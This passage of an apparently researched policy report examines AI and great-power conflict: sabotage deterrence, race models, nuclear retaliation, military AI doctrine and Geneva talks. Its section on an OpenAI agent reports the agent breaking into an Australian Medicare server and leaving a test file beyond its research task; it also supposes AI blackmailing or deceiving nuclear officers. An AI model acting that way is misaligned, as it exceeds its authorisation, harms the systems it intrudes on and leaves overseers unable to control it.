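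A defender of the idea can reply that a state need not act on a single alarm. It could look for confirmation first, or begin with a mild response. Brundage also sees some hope in combining software checks with special hardware that could prove what a chip had been doing without revealing everything else about it. But rivals would have to agree to install this hardware, and states that trusted each other enough to do so would have less need to threaten sabotage.

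#### Where is the line?

Deterrence also requires that a state know what will trigger the punishment. AI companies improve their models every few months, and no single improvement shows that the next one will be decisive. If China set the threshold too low, it would be threatening to sabotage ordinary commercial products. If it waited for proof that an American model could improve itself without human help, it might be too late to sabotage the model.

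Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction want governments to state in advance how they would escalate. Brundage's chapter makes a related proposal to set out several possible responses, each with a specified trigger, and to reserve military action for extreme cases, such as AI that clearly endangers international security by spreading weapons of mass destruction. He distinguishes threatening to punish a state that has broken well-defined safety and security standards from a sudden strike by a frightened rival, which happens partly because no such standards exist. His proposal would make it clearer what would provoke a response, but only after states had agreed on the standards.

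#### Mild sabotage and missile strikes

Mueller sorts preventive attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. A missile strike on a data centre is extreme and easy to trace. A state would hesitate to launch one against a nuclear power, so the threat may not be believable. Corrupting a training run is much less extreme, and the victim may never be sure who did it or even whether anyone did. The attacker has less to fear, but the victim can start the run again.

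Supporters' best answer is that small delays add up. Suppose a project needs five successful training runs in a row, and sabotage ruins each attempt with a probability of 40%. The project has only an 8% chance of completing all five without a setback, and if it repeats each failed run, it will need a little over eight attempts on average instead of five. The delay could give a rival time to catch up, but it would not stop a government determined to continue, which would also improve its security after the first few failures. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would work at all.

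Mueller notes that a low chance of success deters an attack only if trying is expensive, as it nearly always is in ordinary warfare. Suppose a state would pay $2 billion to delay a rival's project by a year, and a hacking operation with a 1% chance of doing so costs $5 million. The operation is worth $20 million on average, so the state will try it, and will probably try again if it fails. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe, states may use it constantly rather than hold it back as a threat.

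Nuclear weapons can deter without being used, whereas rivals that hack each other's AI projects would be provoking each other every week. That might be tolerable if every operation stayed small. But a government that finds hackers in its most important AI project cannot easily tell whether they want to delay it, steal it or prepare for a larger attack. Each side may also be less careful than it would be with missiles because it thinks it can deny responsibility.

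#### Should data centres be easy to destroy?

The theory works only if each side's AI remains vulnerable, but other researchers want to make it less so. The RAND work that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development would not depend on a few places that an enemy could knock out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for resilience, and for ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military AI. The strategy is meant to keep the United States out of disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to leave US leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

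*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise proposes restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to great powers threatening to attack each other over AI.

Hardening data centres makes a preventive attack less useful, but it doesn't reduce the fear that motivates one. Rivals might see a data centre inside a mountain as evidence that its owner has something to hide. Construction also takes years, and a state considering an attack might strike before it is finished. Protection is therefore safest when governments start early and build it for everything important, rather than suddenly for one project.

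### What happens if both sides race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China. In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two partners in crime separately, and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. RAND wrote in its newsletter that the race to AGI could work the same way. Each country may hurry because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge, or both may decide that the dangers of hurrying outweigh the benefits of being first.

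Suppose each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

We can now add a danger that both countries face as soon as either one races, such as losing control of a powerful AI or letting terrorists get hold of it. We assume this danger lowers each country's payoff by 1.5.

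| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Result of holding back | 3 | −0.5 |
| Result of racing | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Because of the shared danger, a country does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, but it still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. Cooperation is therefore possible, but only if each country believes that the other will hold back.

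*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a separate set of RAND models, also extends a game between rivals to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Root finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

In such models, two governments can race towards something both fear, but whether they do depends on the values assumed. If American leaders put the harm to them from the shared danger at 0.5 rather than 1.5, they will race even if they trust China completely. What each side believes about the other also matters. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while many Americans assume that a race is already under way. If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States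 could provoke China into racing by acting as if it already were.

The models also help to explain why a state might prefer sabotage. A state that races because it expects its rival to race gets a payoff of only 0.5. If it could stop the rival with little loss to itself, its payoff might return to nearly 3. Because the race leaves both sides with the same low payoff, each has a reason to sabotage the other's project.

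### Could AI take away the power to retaliate?

Most of the case for preventive war rests on the assumption that a lead in AI could make a state all-powerful. To have that power over a country with nuclear weapons, the state would have to be able to prevent retaliation. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that AI could make this possible by finding and destroying submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by creating an impenetrable missile defence.

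Fearon disputes this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. That would still be true if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

#### Three hundred warheads

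Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and an attacker with superb AI has a 99% chance of destroying each. On average, three will survive. If the outcome for each warhead is independent of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 30,000 per warhead.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If the country kept its warheads in 30 groups of ten, for example on submarines, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each group, three warheads would still survive on average. But there would be about a 74% chance (0.99^30) that none survived, and in the remaining cases ten or more would be left.

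A shared command network could undermine independence even more. The officers who control the warheads may all need an order sent through the same few computers and radio links. Suppose a cyberattack has a 50% chance of cutting every link, and the attacker can then destroy the weapons before anyone repairs the damage. If the cyberattack fails, the attacker still has the 5% chance.

| What the attacker faces | Average number of warheads left to retaliate | Chance of no retaliation |
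|---|---|---|
| 300 separate warheads | 3 | about 5% |
| 30 groups of ten | 3 | about 74% |
| 300 separate warheads that depend on one network, with a 50% chance of disabling it | 1.5 | about 52% |

So a state could have hundreds of well-hidden weapons and still be vulnerable through its communications. But an attacker should not find a 52% chance of success attractive, because if the cyberattack failed, at least one warhead would almost certainly get through.

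Fearon thinks the defender could do a lot to prevent such an attack. It can keep its nuclear systems completely disconnected from outside networks, as it must already do to a large extent. For orders that have to go by radio, it can combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. He adds that communications would be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

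Some precautions would create new dangers. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were dead or unreachable. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to do the same with AI. An attack on such a state's command network could then set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent. A power failure could also set it off if the system mistook the failure for an attack.

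#### Why the attacker could not be sure

The attacker would not know which row of the table applied. In Fearon's account, it would have to find several submarines, launchers on the road, bombers in the air and any bombs buried at unknown sites, all at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, involving sensors, missiles and people doing what the machines cannot. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation. An AI could simulate it many times, but the simulations would contain the same unknowns.

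The defender could also make the attacker's task harder. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, thinks that combining the readings from so many sensors may be too complex for any computer if the defender adds enough decoys. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that even if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could keep them safe in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot go.

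Missile defence has a similar weakness, since a bomb can be delivered without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks concern about American missile defences contributed to this. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in peacetime, much as traffickers do with drugs. In 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia.

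#### Arguing about something nobody can imagine

Defenders of the opposite view can always suppose that the AI is even smarter. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He says that if superintelligence can do anything physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

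He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light. If a general chose between plans by tossing a coin in private, the superintelligence could not know the result until the order went out. It also could not predict whether two countries would be at war in three years, because too much depends on events that nobody can observe.

Rendall and colleagues quote the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence would have powers that people have traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues add that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

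The comparison with gorillas is a good reason for humility, but it gives no guidance about what to do. Fearon's limits are more useful, though they protect the weapons better than the people who control them. He admits that he is not sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or blackmail officers in the nuclear chain of command, or even a country's leaders. He thinks such an AI would cause worse problems than nuclear ones. But no physical law prevents an AI from persuading, bribing or deceiving a few officers, which would be much easier than controlling everyone's minds.

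#### A partial advantage

AI might make a nuclear attack more effective without making it safe for the attacker. If AI raised the chance of destroying each of a rival's 300 warheads from 90% to 99%, the average number of surviving warheads would fall from 30 to 3. Three warheads could still kill millions of people, so Fearon thinks leaders would probably not plan an attack for this reason alone. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side suspects that the other might strike. A government that expected an attack to destroy all but three of its warheads would have a stronger reason to use them early.

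The country whose weapons had become more vulnerable would respond with more missiles, more submarines or new ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon accepts that this could be costly and dangerous. It is also an alternative to preventive war, and most governments that feared for their ability to retaliate would prefer building a few more submarines to bombing a rival. That preference would change if the rival's AI improved faster than shipyards could build.

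### Acting on a mistaken belief

Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, leaders may disagree with him. Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that deterrence depends more on what decision-makers believe and expect about AGI than on how fast it is really arriving. A government could therefore attack to stop a rival from gaining a power that AI could not actually have provided.

In the example at the start of this section, the 30% chance that the rival would get AGI and use it was the government's estimate. If the true chance were 1%, the attack would save 0.3% of what the government values instead of 9%. But the government would act on its estimate. If it attacked and the rival never built AGI, the government could claim the attack had worked.

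Mueller separates the motive for an attack from the decision to carry it out. AI might make leaders afraid, overconfident or confused, but they would still have to conclude that force was a good way to deal with the problem. He assumes that wars do not start by accident. Mistaken beliefs about AI are therefore dangerous mainly when leaders also misjudge the attack itself, for example by believing that the rival will not find out who did it or will be too frightened to respond.

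Leaders' mistakes can also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience or concrete evidence of it. In their view, this disbelief makes governments too complacent about losing control of AI, but also makes preventive war less likely.

It is hard to tell how long this will last. In 2024 an official US commission on China recommended that the US pursue AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In September 2026 the New York Times reported President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements bring leaders closer to the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. But politicians also talk this way about trade and space travel, and they rarely go to war over either.

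If officials do become convinced, those on each side may believe different things. An American president might think the country had a safe lead while Chinese leaders thought the Americans were months away from being able to disarm them. Reassurance from Washington would not help much, because the United States would have every reason to offer it whether or not the Chinese leaders were right. Fearon's countermeasures do not require trusting a rival's assurances. If Chinese leaders knew their own submarines were safe, they would have less need to know what American AI could do.

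### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. A rival's data centres may be too well protected or too numerous to eliminate, and spies could make any lead short-lived. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk rather than let its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if it were obvious that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

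They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and China and the United States might fight over it even without AI. In their view, an AI race would worsen the existing tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

Advanced chips give China and the United States another reason to fight over Taiwan. If China could not buy the best chips, it might care less about keeping Taiwan's factories running, since most of their output would be going to its rival. The United States might be more willing to defend the island if it depended on those chips. But chip factories are delicate, and a war could destroy them or cut them off from the foreign machines and materials they need, so an invasion would be a poor way for China to get chips for itself.

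AI could also affect how each side expects a war over Taiwan to go. American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks that better targeting with AI could help China disable them at the start of an attack. He guesses that AI will help defenders more once several states have it, because attackers must cross open ground or water, where sensors can find them. If so, the danger would be greatest while only China had the better targeting and thought that the United States was about to catch up.

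Nuclear weapons would not necessarily prevent such a war. Fearon compares conflicts before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the prize can outbid a stronger opponent. Neither superpower could occupy the other's capital, but each might think the other would give up Taiwan first.

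AI facilities could become targets even in a war that AI did not cause. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, either superpower might threaten or attack the other's AI industry to put pressure on its government or to weaken its economy and armed forces. A state that would never start a war to destroy its rival's data centres might well destroy them once war had begun. The rival would then have to decide whether the attack was part of the fight over Taiwan or an attempt to weaken it permanently.

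## What doctrine exists for military AI, and what is missing?

Armed forces already have quite a lot of rules for AI. Every army that uses AI in a war must obey laws that are mostly older than the technology. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and governments have argued about such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. The remaining gaps are fairly narrow, but several concern the first hours of a crisis, when leaders are still deciding whether to fight.

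### The law that already applies

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, and that states disagree only about whether to add special rules. The principle of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target or choosing a safer time.

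Suppose software finds an enemy gun parked beside a school. Recognising the gun is easier than judging whether an attack would be proportionate, which depends on the gun's military value that day. A gun that is shelling a town has more value as a target than one that has broken down. Precautions might mean waiting until the children have gone home. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, so she has to judge proportionality before she knows what is next to the target.

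A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review every new weapon and decide whether its use would break the law. Russia and China have joined this treaty. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. No state has to publish its reviews, and no outside body checks them. The treaty gives no guidance on weapons whose software changes after the review. It is also unclear whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a weapon.

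These laws bind everyone, but they mainly govern how states fight. Two governments could obey all of them and still go to war because each misread the other.

### What the American and Chinese forces have written

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though many people think it does. The Pentagon may build an autonomous weapon if senior officials approve it before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this approval, including ones that defend a ship against incoming missiles under human supervision. The directive binds only the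 Department, which can change it without a vote in Congress.

Washington has moved towards adopting military AI faster. In his 2025 national security strategy, President Trump promises that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo on speeding up AI adoption.

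Chinese military writers expect the current form of warfare, which they describe as based on networks and sensors, to be followed by "intelligentized" war. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as approaching. The writers expect AI to speed up command and let people and machines fight in mixed units, and some regard the enemy commander's ability to decide as the main target. Their theory is about how to win and contains little about when an officer may let a machine fire. If the Chinese army has detailed rules on that, it keeps them secret.

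China has told other governments that it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its 2018 proposal defined them narrowly. It covered only weapons that could not be stopped once started and could learn on their own to act in ways their makers did not expect. Under such a ban, China could still build a drone that can be shut off but finds its own targets.

### Promises that bind nobody

Governments have also made political commitments that no court can enforce.

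| Commitment | Who accepted it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on responsible military use of AI (2023) | The United States and more than 50 other states, but not China or Russia | How much testing, training and oversight is enough |
| Documents of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI (2023, 2024, 2026) | A changing group. China and the United States both joined in 2023, and neither did in 2026 | How to turn principles into orders, and what happens to a state that ignores them |
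| UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons (since 2023) | Large majorities, over Russian opposition | Everything that needs a treaty, because these resolutions only recommend |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Presidents Biden and Xi | How either side could check, and what software may do before a human decides |

The nuclear statement is the most relevant to the risk of a great-power war. Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. An early version of the American declaration included a similar promise, but the final version left it out. Neither leader said anything about the software used before the decision. A program could detect an apparent attack, estimate how certain the detection was, rank the possible responses and show a president that she had six minutes left. If she then gave the order herself, both countries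 could say that a human had been in control.

CIGI reports that in September 2025 a commission of experts working for the REAIM summits urged states to ensure that AI can never authorise a nuclear strike. The commission also wanted states to set up a permanent international dialogue on military AI. CIGI doubts that the large powers are listening.

### The Geneva talks

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 member states, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

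On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report that lists possible elements of an agreement. Campaigners hoped the review conference in November would turn them into law. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

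The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without that mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules either.

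States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and the same three countries would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons. The September report may be a better sign of common ground than the 163 votes, because Russia or the United States could have blocked it and did not. Even a binding protocol would cover only autonomous weapons, and not nuclear warning systems, software that advises commanders, or agents that break into computer networks.

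### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, Anthropic tried to use a contract to impose limits on military AI that neither Congress nor any treaty had set. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified military networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the armed forces use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

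In January 2026 Hegseth told the Department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports from a court opinion. Anthropic would not drop its two exceptions. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the government's supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk.

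Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August a judge in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. It held that building restrictions into a model counts as manipulating the product, even if the company has good motives. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed the request's chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

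Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises the Pentagon's position as being that private vendors should not dictate how the armed forces operate. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and no commander wants to find out during a battle that a model will refuse an order. But allowing "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon less than it sounds. No treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's own directive allows them with approval, so the Pentagon is mostly left to limit itself.

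Seventeen former national security officials argued the opposing view in a court filing, saying that no company can promise safe products if the Pentagon may blacklist it for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Limits that depend on the supplier also create a problem abroad, which neither side had reason to raise in court. A foreign government that studied American military AI in January could be wrong about it by April if the Pentagon had switched to another company's model.

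### How to test a system before a war

The first gap is technical. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon has no tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. Accuracy is how often a program is right, and robustness is whether it stays right when conditions change. A program might recognise 98 of 100 tanks in photographs taken during a summer exercise, but far fewer in a winter war against an enemy who covers its tanks with nets. Kuntz thinks the lack of such tools endangers both military effectiveness and compliance with the law of war.

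More tests would help only up to a point. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. The trials must also resemble the war in which the system would be used, and a software update may force the testers to start again.

The computer scientist David Parnas made a similar objection in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. The political scientist Jon Lindsay retells the story in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Parnas wrote that nobody could test the shield's software realistically before its first use, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the battle. Military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging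 notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which is too short for such repairs.

Modern AI learns from examples rather than following rules that programmers write, so Parnas's argument does not carry over exactly. Armies can also run a model through millions of simulated battles, though these rest on guesses about the enemy. They can correct a bad guess during a long war, but at the start of a crisis, when a false reading is most likely to cause a war, the system has never been used against the real enemy.

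In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) notes that American regulators require companies with self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes. This gives civilian regulators an advantage over air forces, which fight too few wars to gather comparable data. Cummings recommends wider partnerships for testing AI in weapons.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), however, lists testing requirements among eight bottlenecks that slow the Pentagon's use of AI. Kuntz and Steckler can both be right, because a test can take a year and still not show how a system will perform in battle. Officials in a hurry may then cut such a test without replacing it with a better one.

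### When may a commander believe the software?

A *decision-support system* analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human commander. Prompt Media, which mentions the targeting software Israel used in Gaza, warns against confusing such systems with autonomous weapons. It adds that operators may come to approve the recommendations automatically. If they do, the systems would work almost like autonomous weapons in practice, though they would remain legally distinct.

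If an officer receives 500 recommendations in a ten-hour shift and takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. Useful doctrine would tell her which facts to check for herself, what to do if she cannot check them in time, and whether anyone will blame her for slowing down. Under the 2023 political declaration, states should train people to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily. The declaration sets no standard for how well a system must perform before a commander may act on its advice.

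An army might reasonably require two sources before an attack, but if one program reads an intercepted phone call and another summarises reports based on the same call, the officer would count one source as two. The same mistake would matter more in a warning that a rival was about to attack. Surprise attacks are so rare that no program that warns of them has much of a track record for a president to judge it by.

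### How to signal with AI

To warn a rival, governments cancel leave, move an aircraft carrier or put bombers on alert, and the rival's analysts can compare these moves with decades of earlier crises. Giving software more control produces no such visible sign, because a warship looks the same whether its guns wait for an officer's order or fire automatically. A government that switched to automatic fire as a threat would have to announce the change for the threat to work, and the rival might think it was bluffing. If the government kept the change secret, a pilot who flew close to test the crew's nerve could wrongly expect a person to hesitate before firing.

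People can also mistake a machine's movements for deliberate signals. When an uncrewed boat turns sharply towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain has to guess whether an admiral ordered the turn, the steering failed or the software was avoiding a fishing net. In 1962 Washington sent Moscow an explanation of its signals to submarines, but navies have no agreed list of what an autonomous boat's movements mean. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but a captain with thirty seconds to decide would not have time to use it.

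### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages the government gave parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On the morning of 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands without a password on a server of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

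OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, the company emailed a public address for security tips, and nobody read the message until the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. An OpenAI executive later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

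Australia treated this as a matter of policing and regulation. It took the portal offline, investigated with the help of its signals intelligence agency and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that he announced AI companies would have to report such breaches and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. Until now, companies have decided for themselves whether to disclose them. The legislation is due in 2027.

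It is less clear which existing rules the agent or its owner broke. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law already prohibits breaking into computers. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but also reports that the police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. The law is hard to apply because a criminal offence usually requires a person with a guilty mind, and OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusion. The government is therefore considering a new offence of failing to prevent such acts.

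International law is similarly hard to apply. A state is normally responsible for what its officials do and for what private people do on its orders or under its control. The United States did not order OpenAI's agent into Medicare. Reading a few files also falls far short of an armed attack, which would give a state the right to defend itself by force.

Australia and the United States are also allies, and the website affected was an old one with health statistics. If the server had belonged to China's defence ministry, and the American company had also worked for the Pentagon, Chinese officials who found the agent themselves would have had to decide whether it was spying, preparing sabotage or looking for a statistic. The company could have truthfully said that nobody told the agent to do it, but a spy agency would say the same. Officials could not have settled the matter by examining the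 files, because the same test file could be a harmless experiment or the first step of an attack. No treaty obliges a government or a company to warn another country that its software has escaped its control.

### How missing rules could lead to war

The most direct danger is that nobody knows the threshold for retaliation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off about ten minutes before they were due. He said he had learned that they might kill 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Iran could not have known in advance how many deaths the president would accept in retaliation for a drone, since he was still deciding that with the operation under way.

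Rules can be just as dangerous if each side has its own and does not know the other's. For example, one navy might tell its crews to shoot at any uncrewed boat that comes within 500 metres, while a rival programs its boats to stay at least 300 metres from foreign ships, which its engineers consider a respectful distance. Both rules are cautious, but the first time the rival's boats followed a ship within 500 metres, the ship would fire on them, and each government would believe that the other had broken an obvious rule.

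Improvising a response takes time that a crisis may not allow. In Australia, a minor incident took nine days to reach the prime minister, even though the company admitted what it had done. Leaders who have never discussed how to respond to a rogue AI agent may use their existing plans, which cover deliberate attacks by people.

All this makes incidents more likely, but incidents don't usually become wars. A government can more easily let the matter drop when it has lost a machine and nobody has died, as Trump did in 2019. Horowitz's finding about new nuclear states fits the idea that unfamiliar weapons are risky, though it doesn't isolate the effect of doctrine. Missing rules seem most dangerous when leaders already expect a war, because they will then read an ambiguous act as its beginning.

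### Do institutions limit what AI can do?

Lindsay doubts that military AI will be as powerful as this discussion assumes. In his view, commercial AI succeeds because peaceful societies give companies plenty of data, many chances to practise, and laws that keep people's behaviour roughly predictable. In war, data is scarce and misleading, practice is rare, and the enemy tries to make the situation unlike anything in the training data.

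Lindsay also thinks people pay too much attention to machines that replace soldiers and too little to what those machines require. Cars replaced horses only after people had built roads, repair shops and petrol stations. An army that wants AI will need standard data, clear procedures and many people to maintain the system. He therefore expects armed forces to become more bureaucratic as they automate, and to use AI mostly in settings that are already orderly.

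If he is right, an army without doctrine for AI will get little from it, however good its models are. Unequal access to AI would then produce a smaller military gap than the difference in models suggests, and governments would have less reason to fear a sudden shift in power. The lack of doctrine would also partly correct itself, because an army would have to write procedures before it could get much use from the software.

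The objection is strongest for ground combat and weakest for computer networks. Networks are man-made and follow strict technical rules, and AI can practise on copies of them constantly. Models have become far better at breaking into them since Lindsay wrote. This fits his theory, which predicts that the institutions that help AI also create more openings for espionage and subversion. The Australian portal was an orderly, peaceful setting of this kind. Leaders also may not share Lindsay's doubts about AI in battle, in which case O'Hanlon's worry about hopes of a quick victory would still apply.

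### When firm rules are dangerous

More doctrine is not always safer, because rules built into software could make a war plan even more rigid than those of 1914. A program will carry out a rule that makes no sense in the situation, whereas a human officer may question it.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Firmer doctrine would have left him less room to doubt the warning. The alarm was false, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds.

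A published threshold can also encourage hostile acts just below it. If a state announces that it will retaliate when an AI agent damages a power station, its rival can infer that entering the station's network without causing damage is fairly safe. If the rival's agent does damage the station, the state must retaliate or lose credibility, even if nobody intended the damage. Leaving the threshold vague avoids both problems, but the rival may misjudge where it lies.

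These objections apply mainly to rules that force someone to act. A rule that a captain must fire on an uncrewed boat at 500 metres leaves him no room for judgment and commits his government to whatever follows. A rule that he must first try to reach the other side by radio would not commit his government to anything, though he may lose the advantage of surprise and occasionally his ship.

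## What happens when people and AI models face simulated crises?

Researchers use wargames to study how leaders with AI would behave in a crisis, and how AI would behave in their place. In these games, players act as governments in an invented dispute. Some players are people with long experience in national security, and others are large language models, which read a description of the crisis and reply with their next move.

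### Twenty-one nuclear crises

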